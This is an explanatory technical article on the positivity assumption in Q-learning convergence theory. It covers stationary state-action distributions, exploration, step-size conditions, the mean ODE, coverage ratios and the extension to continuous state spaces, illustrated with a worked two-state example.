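# The positivity assumption in Q-learning with function approximation: stationary state-action distributions, exploration and rarely visited pairs

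## Q-learning, function approximation and the long-run distribution of the data

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins proposed in 1989, is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. The algorithm estimates the long-run reward of each action available in each situation, and corrects one of those estimates each time it observes the result of an action. The estimates fit in a table when the problem is small, but large problems require a formula with adjustable parameters instead. In 2015 Google DeepMind used a neural network as this formula and reached roughly the level of a professional games tester on 49 Atari games.

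Proofs that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values usually assume positivity, which means that every state-action pair occurs a positive fraction of the time in the long run. Understanding this assumption requires knowing the decision problem, the update rule, and the long-run distribution of the data used in the updates.

### The decision problem and its optimal values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the learner is in a state x, takes an action a, receives a reward r(x,a), and moves to a next state y with probability P(y|x,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … along the path, where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement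 Learning*, scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so that no return can exceed 1/(1−γ). They call this bound, which is 10 for γ = 0.9, the effective horizon because it reflects how many steps ahead still matter.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The optimal Q-function Q*(x,a) is the largest expected return achievable by taking action a in state x and then following a policy. Given Q*, an agent can act optimally without planning ahead by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

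What makes Q* computable is that it satisfies an equation in itself. The Bellman operator T takes any table of values Q and returns a new one:

(TQ)(x,a) = r(x,a) + γ Σ_y P(y|x,a) max_u Q(y,u).

For each state-action pair, T adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action at the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Q* is the only table that T leaves unchanged.

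There is only one because T is a contraction in the sup norm. The sup norm ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖∞ measures the gap between two tables by their largest disagreement at any pair. Apply T to both. The rewards cancel, and what remains at each pair is γ times an average of differences between two maxima. Two maxima can never differ by more than the largest difference between the entries they range over, so

‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖∞ ≤ γ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖∞.

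Repeated application therefore moves any starting table towards Q*. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds shrink the worst error to below one per cent of its initial size. The sup norm treats all pairs alike, however often they appear in the data.

A small example has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Stay always keeps the agent in its current state, and move always takes it to the other. Each step begun in B earns a reward of 1, and each step begun in A earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the best plan is to get to B and remain there, so Q*(B,stay) = 1/(1−0.9) = 10. Moving from A delays that return by one step, so Q*(A,move) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in A for one step before moving gives Q*(A,stay) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and leaving B and then returning immediately gives Q*(B,move) = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1.

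### Learning the values from samples

Applying T requires the transition probabilities and the rewards. Q-learning does without them by using one observed transition at a time. Suppose the learner is in state x, takes a, receives r and lands in y. The temporal difference compares the current estimate with what just happened:

δ = r + γ max_u Q(y,u) − Q(x,a).

The table version then changes a single entry,

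Q(x,a) ← Q(x,a) + αδ,

where the step size α is a small positive number. Every other entry stays as it was. On average over the possible next states, δ equals (TQ)(x,a) − Q(x,a), so each update is a noisy partial step of the Bellman operator at one pair.

The target r + γ max_u Q(y,u) contains the learner's own current estimates, which is called bootstrapping. If the example starts with a table of zeros and α = 0.5, one "stay" in B raises Q(B,stay) to 0.5. A second has the target 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 and raises the entry to 0.975. If the learner later moves from A to B, it receives no reward, but Q(A,move) rises to about 0.44 because the estimate at B has risen. Updates like this spread both information about reward and errors in the estimates backwards through the table.

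A table needs one entry per pair, which is hopeless when the state is, say, a video image. Function approximation replaces it with a formula Q_θ(x,a) that has a manageable number of parameters θ. The update keeps the same temporal difference but spreads the correction over the parameters, in proportion to how strongly each one affects the estimate at the observed pair:

θ ← θ + αδ ∇Q_θ(x,a),

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. In the linear case, which Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, studied, each pair has a fixed list of numerical features φ(x,a), the estimate is Q_θ(x,a) = φ(x,a)ᵀθ, and the gradient is simply φ(x,a). A table is the special case with one feature per pair, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Once pairs share features, a correction made at one pair also shifts the estimates at others, including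 pairs that the learner has never tried.

For a neural network the formula is the same and only the gradient is messier. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2021), in *Asymptotics of Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks*, analysed a network with one hidden layer of N units,

Q_θ(x,a) = (1/√N) Σᵢ Cᵢ σ(Wᵢ·(x,a)),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and training adjusts both the inner weights Wᵢ and the outer weights Cᵢ. They also pointed out a consequence of bootstrapping that causes trouble in the proofs. The update looks like gradient descent on the squared gap between target and estimate, but it differentiates only the estimate and treats the target as a constant. Since the target depends on θ too, the average update need not point downhill on that squared gap. Ordinary regression, where the targets are fixed data, has no such problem.

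Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning that it learns about one policy from data that another policy collects. Wu (2024), in the lecture *Value-based reinforcement learning*, distinguishes the behaviour policy, which interacts with the environment, from the target policy, which the update is about. The maximum in δ makes Q-learning's target policy greedy, whatever the behaviour policy did next. The related algorithm SARSA is on-policy because it replaces the maximum with the value of the action actually taken at y. Off-policy learning lets the learner explore freely, or learn from somebody else's records, and still aim at optimal values. However, the data may contain little information about the states that the optimal policy would visit.

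### The Markov chain behind the data

How often each state-action pair appears depends on how the data are collected. A simulator that can start from any pair can sample every pair equally often. Real experience usually comes as a single long trajectory, in which the learner chooses its actions but controls its states only indirectly.

A behaviour policy b(a|x) gives the probability of taking action a in state x. When b is fixed, the sequence of state-action pairs is a Markov chain that moves from (x,a) to (y,u) with probability P(y|x,a)b(u|y). The states alone also form a Markov chain.

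A chain is irreducible if it can get from every state to every other state, in some number of steps, with positive probability. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, a computer-checked convergence proof, Zhang (2025) expresses this condition by requiring that, for any i and j, some power of the transition matrix has a positive entry in row i, column j. A state is transient if the chain may never return after leaving it. A finite chain visits a transient state only finitely many times, so the fraction of time it spends there goes to zero.

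A stationary distribution μ is a set of state probabilities that one step of the chain leaves unchanged:

μ(y) = Σ_x Σ_a μ(x)b(a|x)P(y|x,a).

A finite irreducible Markov chain has exactly one stationary distribution μ, and μ is positive at every state. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) relies on this standard fact in its treatment of Q-learning. To see why μ is positive everywhere, note that some state x must have μ(x) > 0. Because the chain is irreducible, it can reach any state y from x in some number of steps n with probability c > 0. Running the chain for n steps leaves μ unchanged, so μ(y) is at least cμ(x). μ also gives the long-run fraction of time the chain spends in each state, wherever it starts, and does not depend on the discount factor.

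For pairs, the long-run fraction is a product:

μ(x,a) = μ(x)b(a|x).

Only the second factor is directly the experimenter's choice. Some analyses sidestep this by drawing pairs independently. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026), for instance, samples states from a distribution that need have nothing to do with b. Along a trajectory, μ(x) itself depends on b, sometimes drastically. (Notation is a nuisance here. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos write π for the long-run distribution, while Melo and colleagues write π for the policy.)

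Return to the two states. Let the behaviour policy choose "move" with probability p in A and with probability q in B. Every crossing from A to B must precede a crossing back before the next one can happen, so over a long run the two kinds of crossing are equally frequent: μ(A)p = μ(B)q. Together with μ(A) + μ(B) = 1 this gives

μ(A) = q/(p+q), μ(B) = p/(p+q).

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, a visit to A lasts 100 steps on average and a visit to B lasts two, so the chain spends 100 of every 102 steps, about 98 per cent, in A. Multiplying each state's share of the time by its action probabilities gives the four pair frequencies. The last column shows the result of the same calculation with p = 0.

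| Pair | Formula | p = 0.01, q = 0.5 | p = 0, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,stay) | q(1−p)/(p+q) | 99/102 ≈ 0.9706 | 1 |
| (A,move) | pq/(p+q) | 1/102 ≈ 0.0098 | 0 |
| (B,stay) | p(1−q)/(p+q) | 1/102 ≈ 0.0098 | 0 |
| (B,move) | pq/(p+q) | 1/102 ≈ 0.0098 | 0 |

In B, the policy chooses "stay" and "move" with equal probability, but each of B's state-action pairs makes up less than one per cent of the data because the policy rarely chooses "move" in the other state. An optimal policy would spend nearly all its time on (B,stay).

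When p = 0, the policy never moves out of A. A trajectory that starts in A never reaches B, and one that starts in B leaves after two steps on average and does not return, so B is transient. Excluding one action in A therefore removes three of the four state-action pairs from the long-run data, including both pairs in B, where the policy gives every action positive probability. The University of Edinburgh's *Randomness and Computation 2023 Tutorial 5* (2023) sets the same chain as an exercise about a frog on two lily pads, with questions about what happens when p or q is zero. If both are zero, the frog stays where it started, so the chain has many stationary distributions and the long-run frequencies depend on the starting state.

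At the other extreme, p = q = 1, the chain alternates between A and B forever. It still spends half its time in each state, but from a known starting state the probability of being in A switches between 0 and 1 at every step and never converges. Many theorems therefore require the chain to be aperiodic as well as irreducible, which rules out such cycles and ensures that the state probabilities converge to μ.

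### Step sizes and the mean ODE

Individual updates are noisy, so the step sizes αₜ have to shrink, though not too fast. The usual step-size conditions, named after Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, are

Σₜ αₜ = ∞ and Σₜ αₜ² < ∞.

The infinite sum lets the estimates move as far as they need to from any starting values. The finite sum of squares controls the noise. When independent errors of bounded variance are each multiplied by their step size, their total variance is at most proportional to Σαₜ², so the remaining noise eventually becomes negligible. The choice αₜ = 1/(t+1) meets both conditions. A constant step size fails the second, and 1/(t+1)² fails the first, so the estimates may stop short of the correct values.

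Small steps also make the algorithm easier to analyse. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats updates of this kind as a noisy version of Euler's method, which approximates the solution of a differential equation by taking short straight steps. Here the equation is the mean ODE, whose solution follows the average direction of the updates.

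For a table one can derive it by counting. Take a stretch of n steps, long enough for the visit frequencies to be close to μ, but late enough in training that the estimates hardly change during it and the step size is roughly a constant α. About nμ(x,a) of those steps land on the pair (x,a), and each moves its entry by α[(TQ)(x,a) − Q(x,a)] on average. Measure time by accumulated step size, so that the stretch lasts nα units. Dividing the total movement by the elapsed time gives

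dQ(x,a)/dt = μ(x,a)[(TQ)(x,a) − Q(x,a)].

So μ enters as a weight because a pair contributes to the average update only when the data contain it. Consecutive samples are not independent. With p = 0.01, the learner typically sees A a hundred times in a row. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) addresses this kind of dependence. Intuitively, even hundreds of steps late in training move the estimates very little, so the runs average out before they can distort the estimates.

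With parameters, the contributions of all pairs add up in one equation:

dθ/dt = Σ_(x,a) μ(x,a)[(TQ_θ)(x,a) − Q_θ(x,a)] ∇Q_θ(x,a).

Melo and colleagues studied whether solutions of the linear version of this equation settle at a single point. In this version, the weights can affect the final estimates as well as the speed of convergence. Suppose that (A,stay) and (B,stay) share a single parameter θ, which no other pair uses, and that γ = 0, so only immediate rewards count. The first pair pulls θ towards 0 with weight 99/102, and the second pulls it towards 1 with weight 1/102. As a result, θ settles at 0.01, whereas equal weights would give 0.5.

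A table requires no such compromise because each pair has its own entry, and μ(x,a) determines how fast that entry changes. At p = 0.01, the entry for (A,stay) responds to a given Bellman error 99 times as fast as any of the other three. At p = 0, μ is zero for the other three pairs, so their entries keep their initial values, right or wrong, apart from a few early updates if the trajectory begins in B. The positivity assumption exists to exclude this case.

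## What the positivity assumption says and how it differs from similar conditions

Positivity is a statement about one fixed behaviour policy b and the long-run frequencies μ that it produces. It says that these frequencies do not depend on the starting state and that

μ(x,a) > 0 for every state x and every action a.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos require the fraction of time that the chain spends in each state x to converge, with probability one, to a positive limit μ(x) that is the same from every starting point. Their learner chooses uniformly among K actions, so each state-action pair has frequency μ(x)/K, but they add that the proofs work for any fixed policy that gives every pair positive frequency. Lee (2022), in *Final Iteration Convergence Bound of Q-Learning*, applies the condition to pairs instead of states and writes the frequency as μ(x)b(a|x).

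The stationary probability of a state-action pair is the stationary probability of the state times the probability that the policy chooses the action in that state. This product is positive only if both factors are, so the positivity assumption requires that the learner keep returning to every state and that the policy give every action a fixed positive probability in every state.

Positivity means that the chain keeps returning to every state-action pair, with a finite average number of steps between visits. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) defines the mean recurrence time of a state as the expected number of steps from one visit to the next. It cites the standard result that, in an irreducible chain with a stationary distribution μ, μ(x) is 1 divided by the mean recurrence time of x. The same holds for pairs. In the two-state example with p = 0.01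 and q = 0.5, the pair (A,move) has frequency 1/102, so moves out of A are 102 steps apart on average.

### Infinitely many visits

Many convergence theorems for tabular methods require a similar-sounding condition, that the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Positivity implies this, as Lee points out, because a pair that makes up a fixed positive share of an infinite trajectory is visited infinitely often. The converse also holds for a finite chain under a fixed policy, but the two conditions are no longer equivalent when the policy changes over time.

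Suppose a learner has one state and two actions, and at each time t = 2, 3, 4, … it independently chooses the second action with probability 1/t. The expected number of times it tries this action up to time n is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without bound, roughly like the logarithm of n. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, the learner tries the action infinitely often with probability one. But it tries the action only about 13 times on average in the first million steps, and the action's long-run frequency is zero.

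Whether the estimate still converges depends on the step sizes. Suppose that the action always pays 1, that γ = 0, and that its estimate starts at 0, so the initial error is 1. If all pairs share the step size 1/t, then at time t the error is multiplied by 1 − 1/t with probability 1/t and otherwise stays the same. On average, this multiplies the error by 1 − 1/t². The product of these factors over all t from 2 onwards is 1/2, so the average error approaches 1/2 rather than 0. This happens because the total expected step size, the sum of 1/t² over the same t, is finite (about 0.64).

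If the step size instead depends on the action's own visit count, and is 1/(1+N) at the N-th try, then the estimate after N tries is N/(N+1), which converges to 1. Convergence is slow, though, since 13 tries in a million steps give an estimate of 13/14, or about 0.93.

*Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021), where "MDPs" are Markov decision processes, gives the general condition behind both results in its review of tabular Q-learning. The condition counts a pair's step size as zero whenever the learner is at another pair, and requires each pair's step sizes to sum to infinity. Step sizes of the form 1/(1+N) satisfy it if the learner visits every pair infinitely often. A shared step size of 1/t satisfies it under positivity, because the learner then visits (x,a) once every 1/μ(x,a) steps on average, so that pair's step sizes sum to about a fraction μ(x,a) of an infinite total. If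 visit frequencies tend to zero, the shared step size can fail the condition, as it does here. This matters more for function approximation than for tables, because pairs that share parameters usually don't have their own step sizes.

If the state space is infinite, a state can be visited infinitely often while its long-run share of visits is zero, even under a fixed policy. For example, a random walk on the integers that steps left or right with equal probability returns to 0 infinitely often with probability 1, but the mean time between returns is infinite and the share of time spent at 0 tends to zero.

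Lee also mentions the related cover-time condition, under which the learner can expect to visit every pair at least once within a fixed period. The 1/t learner violates this too. At any time t, it has a one-half chance of not trying the action again until after time 2t, so the waits grow without limit.

### Conditions on the policy and the chain

Positivity requires every state-action pair to have positive long-run frequency, so a policy that explores every action may not satisfy it. Suppose a robot starts in a hallway with two doors and picks one at random, and the door locks behind it. The policy b gives each door probability 1/2, but the robot never returns to the hallway, so both hallway pairs have long-run frequency zero. Changing b would not make either frequency positive.

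Whether irreducibility implies positivity depends on which chain is irreducible. In the two-state example with p = q = 1, the chain of states is irreducible, but the learner never stays put, so μ(A,stay) and μ(B,stay) are both zero. Positivity follows if the chain of state-action *pairs* is finite and irreducible, meaning that it can get from every pair to every other.

Conversely, a stationary distribution can be positive everywhere without irreducibility. Suppose there are two states, each with two actions that both leave the learner where it is. A policy that picks actions at random has a stationary distribution with weight 1/4 on each of the four state-action pairs, but a trajectory that starts in one state never reaches the other. The requirement that the frequencies be the same from every starting state excludes this case. The case would be harmless if the data did not come from a trajectory.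 Lee, for instance, analyses a learner that draws a state from a fixed distribution at every step. Such a sampler would visit both states, and positivity is then a property of the sampling distribution.

A uniform lower bound, μ(x,a) ≥ μ_min > 0, is no stronger than positivity in a single finite problem, because the smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive. It is stronger when there are infinitely many states. For example, a counter that goes up by one with probability 1/2 and otherwise drops back to zero spends half its time at 0, a quarter at 1, an eighth at 2 and so on. Every state has positive frequency, but the frequencies have no positive lower bound. A uniform bound is also stronger when a theorem covers a range of policies. In the two-state example, every p between 0 and 1 (with q = 0.5) gives positivity, but the frequency of (A,move) is always below p, so no single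 positive bound works for every p.

Convergence rates depend on how large μ_min is, not only on whether it is positive. μ_min cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of state-action pairs, so in a problem with a million pairs it is at most one in a million.

### Conditions on features and on coverage of a target policy

With linear function approximation, many proofs replace positivity by a condition on the feature covariance matrix Σ, the average of φ(x,a)φ(x,a)ᵀ under μ. The matrix is positive definite if vᵀΣv > 0 for every nonzero vector v, and writing this out gives

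vᵀΣv = Σ_(x,a) μ(x,a)(φ(x,a)ᵀv)².

(The Σ on the right is an ordinary sum.) The expression is zero only if φ(x,a)ᵀv = 0 at every pair that has positive frequency. If Σ is positive definite, any two different parameter vectors therefore give different values at some pair that has positive frequency.

For a table, Σ is a diagonal matrix with the frequencies μ(x,a) on the diagonal, so it is positive definite exactly when positivity holds. For other features, neither condition implies the other. If the only feature equals 1 at every pair, then Σ is the number 1, even when the learner visits only one pair. With two features that both equal 1 everywhere, Σ is singular whatever the data, because no data can separate their parameters. Σ is positive definite if positivity holds and the features are linearly independent, but this is not enough to guarantee convergence with linear features.

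Causal inference has an assumption also called positivity, or overlap. In a study of a single treatment, it requires every type of patient to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1 of receiving the treatment. Evaluating a treatment policy from records requires b(a|x) > 0 wherever that policy might take action a in state x. Suppose a clinic stocks three drugs and its doctors have only ever prescribed two of them. Overlap holds for the policy "always give the first drug", since the records include patients who received it, but positivity in the Q-learning sense fails because the third drug was never prescribed. This matters because the Q-learning target contains a maximum over all three drugs, so an arbitrary starting value for the missing drug can enter the targets of the others.

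Overlap keeps importance weights finite. Melo and colleagues sketch a variant of Q-learning that multiplies the estimate at the next pair by the ratio of the target policy's action probability to the behaviour policy's, and this ratio is undefined where the behaviour policy's probability is zero. Overlap does not ensure that the process keeps returning to a given state.

Coverage ratios put states and actions together and ask how much, rather than whether. For a target policy and a starting state, let d(x,a) be the discounted share of time that the policy spends at each pair, that is, (1−γ) times the sum over t of γᵗ times the probability of being at (x,a) at time t. The coverage ratio of the policy is the largest value of

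d(x,a)/μ(x,a)

over all pairs, with pairs that the policy never visits counting as zero. Another name for it, or for its largest value over all policies, is the concentrability coefficient. (Definitions vary, and some use an average in place of the maximum.)

In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the optimal policy from A moves once and then stays in B, so d is 0.1 at (A,move) and 0.9 at (B,stay). When p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, both pairs have frequency 1/102 in the data, which gives ratios of 10.2 and 91.8. The coverage ratio is the larger of these, 91.8. It is large even though positivity holds. In a finite problem, positivity guarantees that no policy's coverage ratio exceeds 1/μ_min, which is 102 here.

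The ratio for a single policy can also be small when positivity fails. If we replace the trajectory with a fixed dataset, half of it from (A,move) and half from (B,stay), the optimal policy's ratio falls to 1.8 even though the other two pairs are missing. Theories of learning from fixed data rely on this possibility.

### Absorbing states and restarts

Taken literally, the positivity assumption fails for every task that ends, because such a task finishes in an absorbing state, which the process never leaves. For example, if the data consist of one play of a game followed by an endless stay in the final state, that state has frequency 1 and every position in the game has frequency 0, under any policy.

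In practice, the learner starts another episode when one ends, and Huang treats the sequence of episodes as one endless process in which a terminal state lasts one time step and then leads to the start of the next episode. The main condition is that the average episode length is finite under every policy. A time limit guarantees this. Balancing a pole without a time limit does not meet the condition, because a policy that never drops the pole never finishes an episode. Under these conditions, Huang proves that the process has a unique stationary distribution for every policy, which contradicts the common view that long-run distributions are relevant only to continuing tasks. Setting the discount factor to zero at terminal states prevents rewards from the next episode from affecting the values learned for the current one.

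A unique stationary distribution can still give some state-action pairs probability zero. Suppose that in the opening position "left" ends the game and "right" leads to a side room, where either action ends it. If the policy goes right with probability 0.1, the average cycle lasts 2.1 steps, including one in the terminal state, and the room takes up 0.1/2.1 of the time, just under five per cent. If the policy never goes right, the stationary distribution is still unique, but the room has frequency zero. A time limit can also exclude positions. If episodes stop after five steps, a position six steps from the start never appears in the data under any policy.

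So restarts solve the hallway problem if episodes begin in the hallway, but the learner still has to reach everything else between restarts.

### Continuous states

Suppose the state is a position between 0 and 1, and the learner's visits are spread evenly over the interval. The probability that it ever lands exactly on 0.5 is zero, even over an infinite trajectory. Every state-action pair has μ(x,a) = 0, so even this ideal coverage fails the definition for finite problems. Researchers have replaced that definition with several other conditions.

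Melo and colleagues work with a compact state space and finitely many actions. They assume that the chain is uniformly ergodic, meaning that its distribution approaches μ at the same geometric rate from every starting point. They also assume that b(a|x) > 0 for every action a and every state x outside a set of probability zero under μ. They describe these conditions together as the continuous counterpart of visiting every pair infinitely often. The chain visits every region that has positive probability under μ, and the policy tries every action there.

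The condition on states is weaker than it looks, because it concerns only regions that μ already includes. A chain that leaves the right half of the interval and never returns can be uniformly ergodic, with a μ that assigns zero probability to the right half. Applied to a finite problem, the same wording would allow transient states. A further assumption compensates for this by requiring the features to be linearly independent as functions under μ, so that features that differ only where μ is zero count as identical. For table features, this assumption implies full positivity, because the feature of a pair with zero frequency counts as the zero function, and a set that contains the zero function is not linearly independent.

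A more concrete approach is to divide the state space into finitely many bins and run ordinary Q-learning as if each bin were a state. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* proves that this quantised Q-learning converges if the states have a unique stationary distribution under the behaviour policy, the learner visits every bin-action pair infinitely often, and each pair's step size is based on its own visit count. The error bounds also assume that every bin has positive probability under μ. The finite theory does not apply directly because the learner's next state depends on its exact position within the current bin, which the table does not record, so the sequence of bins is not a Markov chain.

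The limit is the optimal Q-function of a simplified problem in which each bin's rewards and transitions are averages over the states inside it, weighted by μ. These averages divide by μ(bin), so every bin must have positive mass. The weights also affect the learned values. Suppose the reward equals the position x, and γ = 0. For the bin from 0 to 0.5, the learned value is 0.25 if visits are spread evenly within the bin, but 1/3 if their density rises in proportion to x. *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning* (2025), which studies how to choose the bins when the state space is unbounded, notes that someone who knows the model can put all of a bin's weight on its median to reduce the error, while a learner has to accept the weights that its exploration policy produces.

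Finer bins reduce the averaging error but leave fewer visits to each bin. For a compact space of dimension d, the error bounds in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* fall in proportion to M^(−1/d), where M is the number of bins. Halving the error bound in three dimensions therefore takes eight times as many bins, and the average bin receives an eighth of the visits. The paper's fisheries example, in which the state is the size of a fish population, has up to 200 bins and 70 possible actions, or 14,000 pairs. The learned values approached those of the original problem as the bins became finer, but the training set also grew in proportion to the number of bins.

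Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, shows that positivity on bins does not require an underlying Markov chain; it is enough that long-run averages converge and that their limit gives every bin of states and actions positive mass. If each feature equals 1 on one bin and 0 elsewhere, the inverse of Σ has diagonal entries 1/μ(bin), and projecting a function onto the features replaces its values on each bin with their average. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so the projection does not increase sup-norm errors, and the projected Bellman operator is still a contraction.

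Two methods from 2026 replace bins with a kernel, a function κ that says how much weight a data point at one pair has for the estimate at another. Wang (2026), in *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL*, keeps every visited pair in memory together with a weight. The estimate at a pair z is, roughly, an average of past Bellman targets in which nearby data count most, and the algorithm normalises it by an estimate of

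∫ κ(z,u) μ(du),

the kernel-weighted share of the data around z. The kernel is a bell curve whose width σ the user chooses. It is never zero, so on a compact space this share is positive everywhere, including places that the learner never visits. Uniform ergodicity is then sufficient for the estimates to converge, with probability one and uniformly over all pairs.

They converge to the fixed point of a smoothed Bellman operator, and its distance from Q* is where positivity returns. If Q* changes by at most L per unit of distance and the actions are continuous too, Wang bounds the distance, for small enough σ, by

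(2L / (v(1−γ))) · (p_max/p_min) · √D · σ,

where D is the combined dimension of states and actions, v is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the shape of the space, and p_max and p_min are the largest and smallest values of the density of μ. If the density comes arbitrarily close to zero, the bound is infinite. This is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the learner's visits all fall in the left half of the interval. The estimate at 0.9 still converges, but to an average of values from the left half, with the most weight near 0.5. A narrower kernel concentrates the weight closer to 0.5 and never brings in any information about 0.9.

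The later method, which Wang (2026) presents in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, has a coefficient θ(ℓ) for every point ℓ of an auxiliary space that may be infinite. One averaging operation builds a Q-function from the coefficients, and another turns its Bellman update back into coefficients. Neither can enlarge the worst error, so the full cycle is still a contraction with factor γ. Positivity becomes the condition that

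c(ℓ) = ∫ κ(ℓ,z) μ(dz) ≥ c_min > 0 for every ℓ.

Each coefficient must receive a minimum share of the data, after weighting by the kernel. In the tabular case, ℓ runs over the pairs, κ is 1 for the pair itself and 0 otherwise, and c(ℓ) is μ(x,a), so the condition is a lower bound on μ_min. With a broader kernel, data from many pairs can count toward one coefficient, so the condition can hold even if some of those pairs have frequency zero.

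Wang gives two versions of the algorithm. The unnormalised version updates each coefficient in proportion to κ, so c(ℓ) multiplies the speed of that coefficient in the mean ODE, as μ(x,a) does for a table. The guaranteed rate of convergence of the ODE is c_min(1−γ). The normalised version divides each update by a running estimate of c(ℓ), which removes this factor and raises the guaranteed rate to 1−γ, a hundredfold increase when c_min = 0.01. This improvement applies only to the average motion. Dividing by a small number also magnifies the noise in each update, so the normalised version may need initial steps up to 1/c_min times smaller to keep the estimates bounded.

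## Why a table of values needs every pair to be visited

The proof that Q-learning with a table finds the optimal values requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. Under these conditions, the Bellman operator T is a contraction in the sup norm, and Q* is the only table it leaves unchanged. The remaining conditions concern the updates.

### The average update and where it comes to rest

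In the mean ODE for a table q, each entry moves at the rate μ(x,a)[(Tq)(x,a) − q(x,a)]. To put all the entries into one equation, write q as one long vector and put the frequencies μ(x,a) on the diagonal of a matrix D, with zeros elsewhere. Then

dq/dt = D(Tq − q).

Lee and He (2019), in *A Unified Switching System Perspective and O.D.E. Analysis of Q-Learning Algorithms*, analysed this equation for a learner that draws its pairs independently from μ. If the learner updated every pair at every step, D would be the identity matrix and the equation would not depend on the frequencies.

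For the estimates to follow the ODE to a limit, the step sizes must satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. A constant step size α gives the same average motion, but the noise persists. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation*, ran Q-learning for 300,000 steps with several constant step sizes, and the estimates kept fluctuating around Q*, more widely when the steps were larger. The long-run average of the estimates also differs slightly from Q*. This bias is proportional to α if every state has a single optimal action, but can be of order √α if optimal actions tie.

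The estimates must also stay bounded, which is easy to show for a table. Suppose that no reward exceeds R in absolute value and that every initial entry lies between −B and B, where B is at least R/(1−γ). No target can then exceed R + γB in absolute value, which is at most B. An update with a step size of at most 1 moves an entry part or all of the way to its target, so no entry leaves the interval. This argument doesn't assume positivity, so an unvisited pair can make the table wrong but can't make the estimates grow without limit.

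The last premise is that every μ(x,a) is positive. The ODE is at rest where D(Tq − q) = 0. Positivity makes D invertible, so this equation reduces to Tq = q, and the only rest point is Q*.

It remains to show that every path leads there. Let M be the largest absolute error in the table, and suppose that it occurs at (x,a) as an overestimate, so that q(x,a) = Q*(x,a) + M. Since T shrinks errors by a factor of γ, (Tq)(x,a) is at most Q*(x,a) + γM. The entry is therefore falling at a rate of at least μ(x,a)(1−γ)M. By the same reasoning, an underestimate of size M is rising at least that fast. Smaller errors elsewhere may grow for a while, but the largest error always shrinks, and

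M(t) ≤ M(0) e^(−μ_min(1−γ)t).

Lee and He instead bound the error q − Q* between the solutions of two simpler systems. The lower system replaces the maximum at the next state with the estimate for the action that is optimal there, which is never larger. The upper system replaces max q − max Q* with the largest difference at any single action, which is never smaller. The errors in both systems go to zero because, in each row of their matrices, the diagonal entry exceeds the others combined in magnitude by μ(x,a)(1−γ), a margin that disappears if the pair's frequency μ(x,a) is zero.

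For fixed frequencies, a one-line argument shows that the map q + D(Tq − q) is a contraction when every frequency is positive, although Lee and He thought this non-trivial to show. The map replaces each entry with a weighted average, (1−μ(x,a))q(x,a) + μ(x,a)(Tq)(x,a), so it multiplies the distance between two tables by at most 1 − μ_min(1−γ). With a step size α, this factor becomes 1 − αμ_min(1−γ), which is the decay rate in Lee's error bound. If any frequency is zero, the factor is 1 and the errors need not shrink.

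Zhang's computer-checked proof also depends on a factor of this kind. The sup norm has corners, which makes it awkward for arguments that use gradients, so Zhang measures the error by the m-th root of the sum of its m-th powers. This norm is smooth, and close to the sup norm when m is large. With the factor above and n pairs in the table, the proof needs

(1 − μ_min(1−γ)) n^(1/m) < 1.

In the two-state example, where n = 4, γ = 0.9 and the smallest frequency is 1/102, m has to be at least 1,414. If the smallest frequency were zero, no m would be large enough.

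### What the classical theorems assume

The original convergence proofs require infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, but no particular visit frequency. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) assume a finite problem, bounded rewards, and step sizes that meet the Robbins–Monro conditions separately for each pair. Those conditions require each pair's step sizes to sum to infinity, which is possible only if the learner updates the pair infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan call infinitely many updates the most important condition of the theorem, and they argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. The transitions need not form a trajectory, so each may start in a different state from the one where the previous transition ended.

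Their proof turns the learner's history into a card game. Each card records one transition and its step size, and the oldest cards are near the bottom of the deck. The bottom card lists the initial estimates. To take action a in state x, a player discards cards from the top until one matches (x,a), then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is that card's step size. On heads, the player collects the recorded reward, moves to the recorded next state, and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps looking for a matching card. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial estimate for (x,a), and the game ends.

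The Q-learning estimates after n transitions are exactly the optimal values of this game when it starts with n cards. If the deck contains infinitely many cards for each pair and the step sizes sum to infinity, the chance of reaching the bottom within any fixed number of moves goes to zero as n grows, and the game increasingly resembles the real problem. A pair's initial estimate still has a weight of 1/8 after three visits with α = 0.5. If the pair is never visited, the weight stays at 1, and a player who chooses that pair receives the initial estimate as the final reward.

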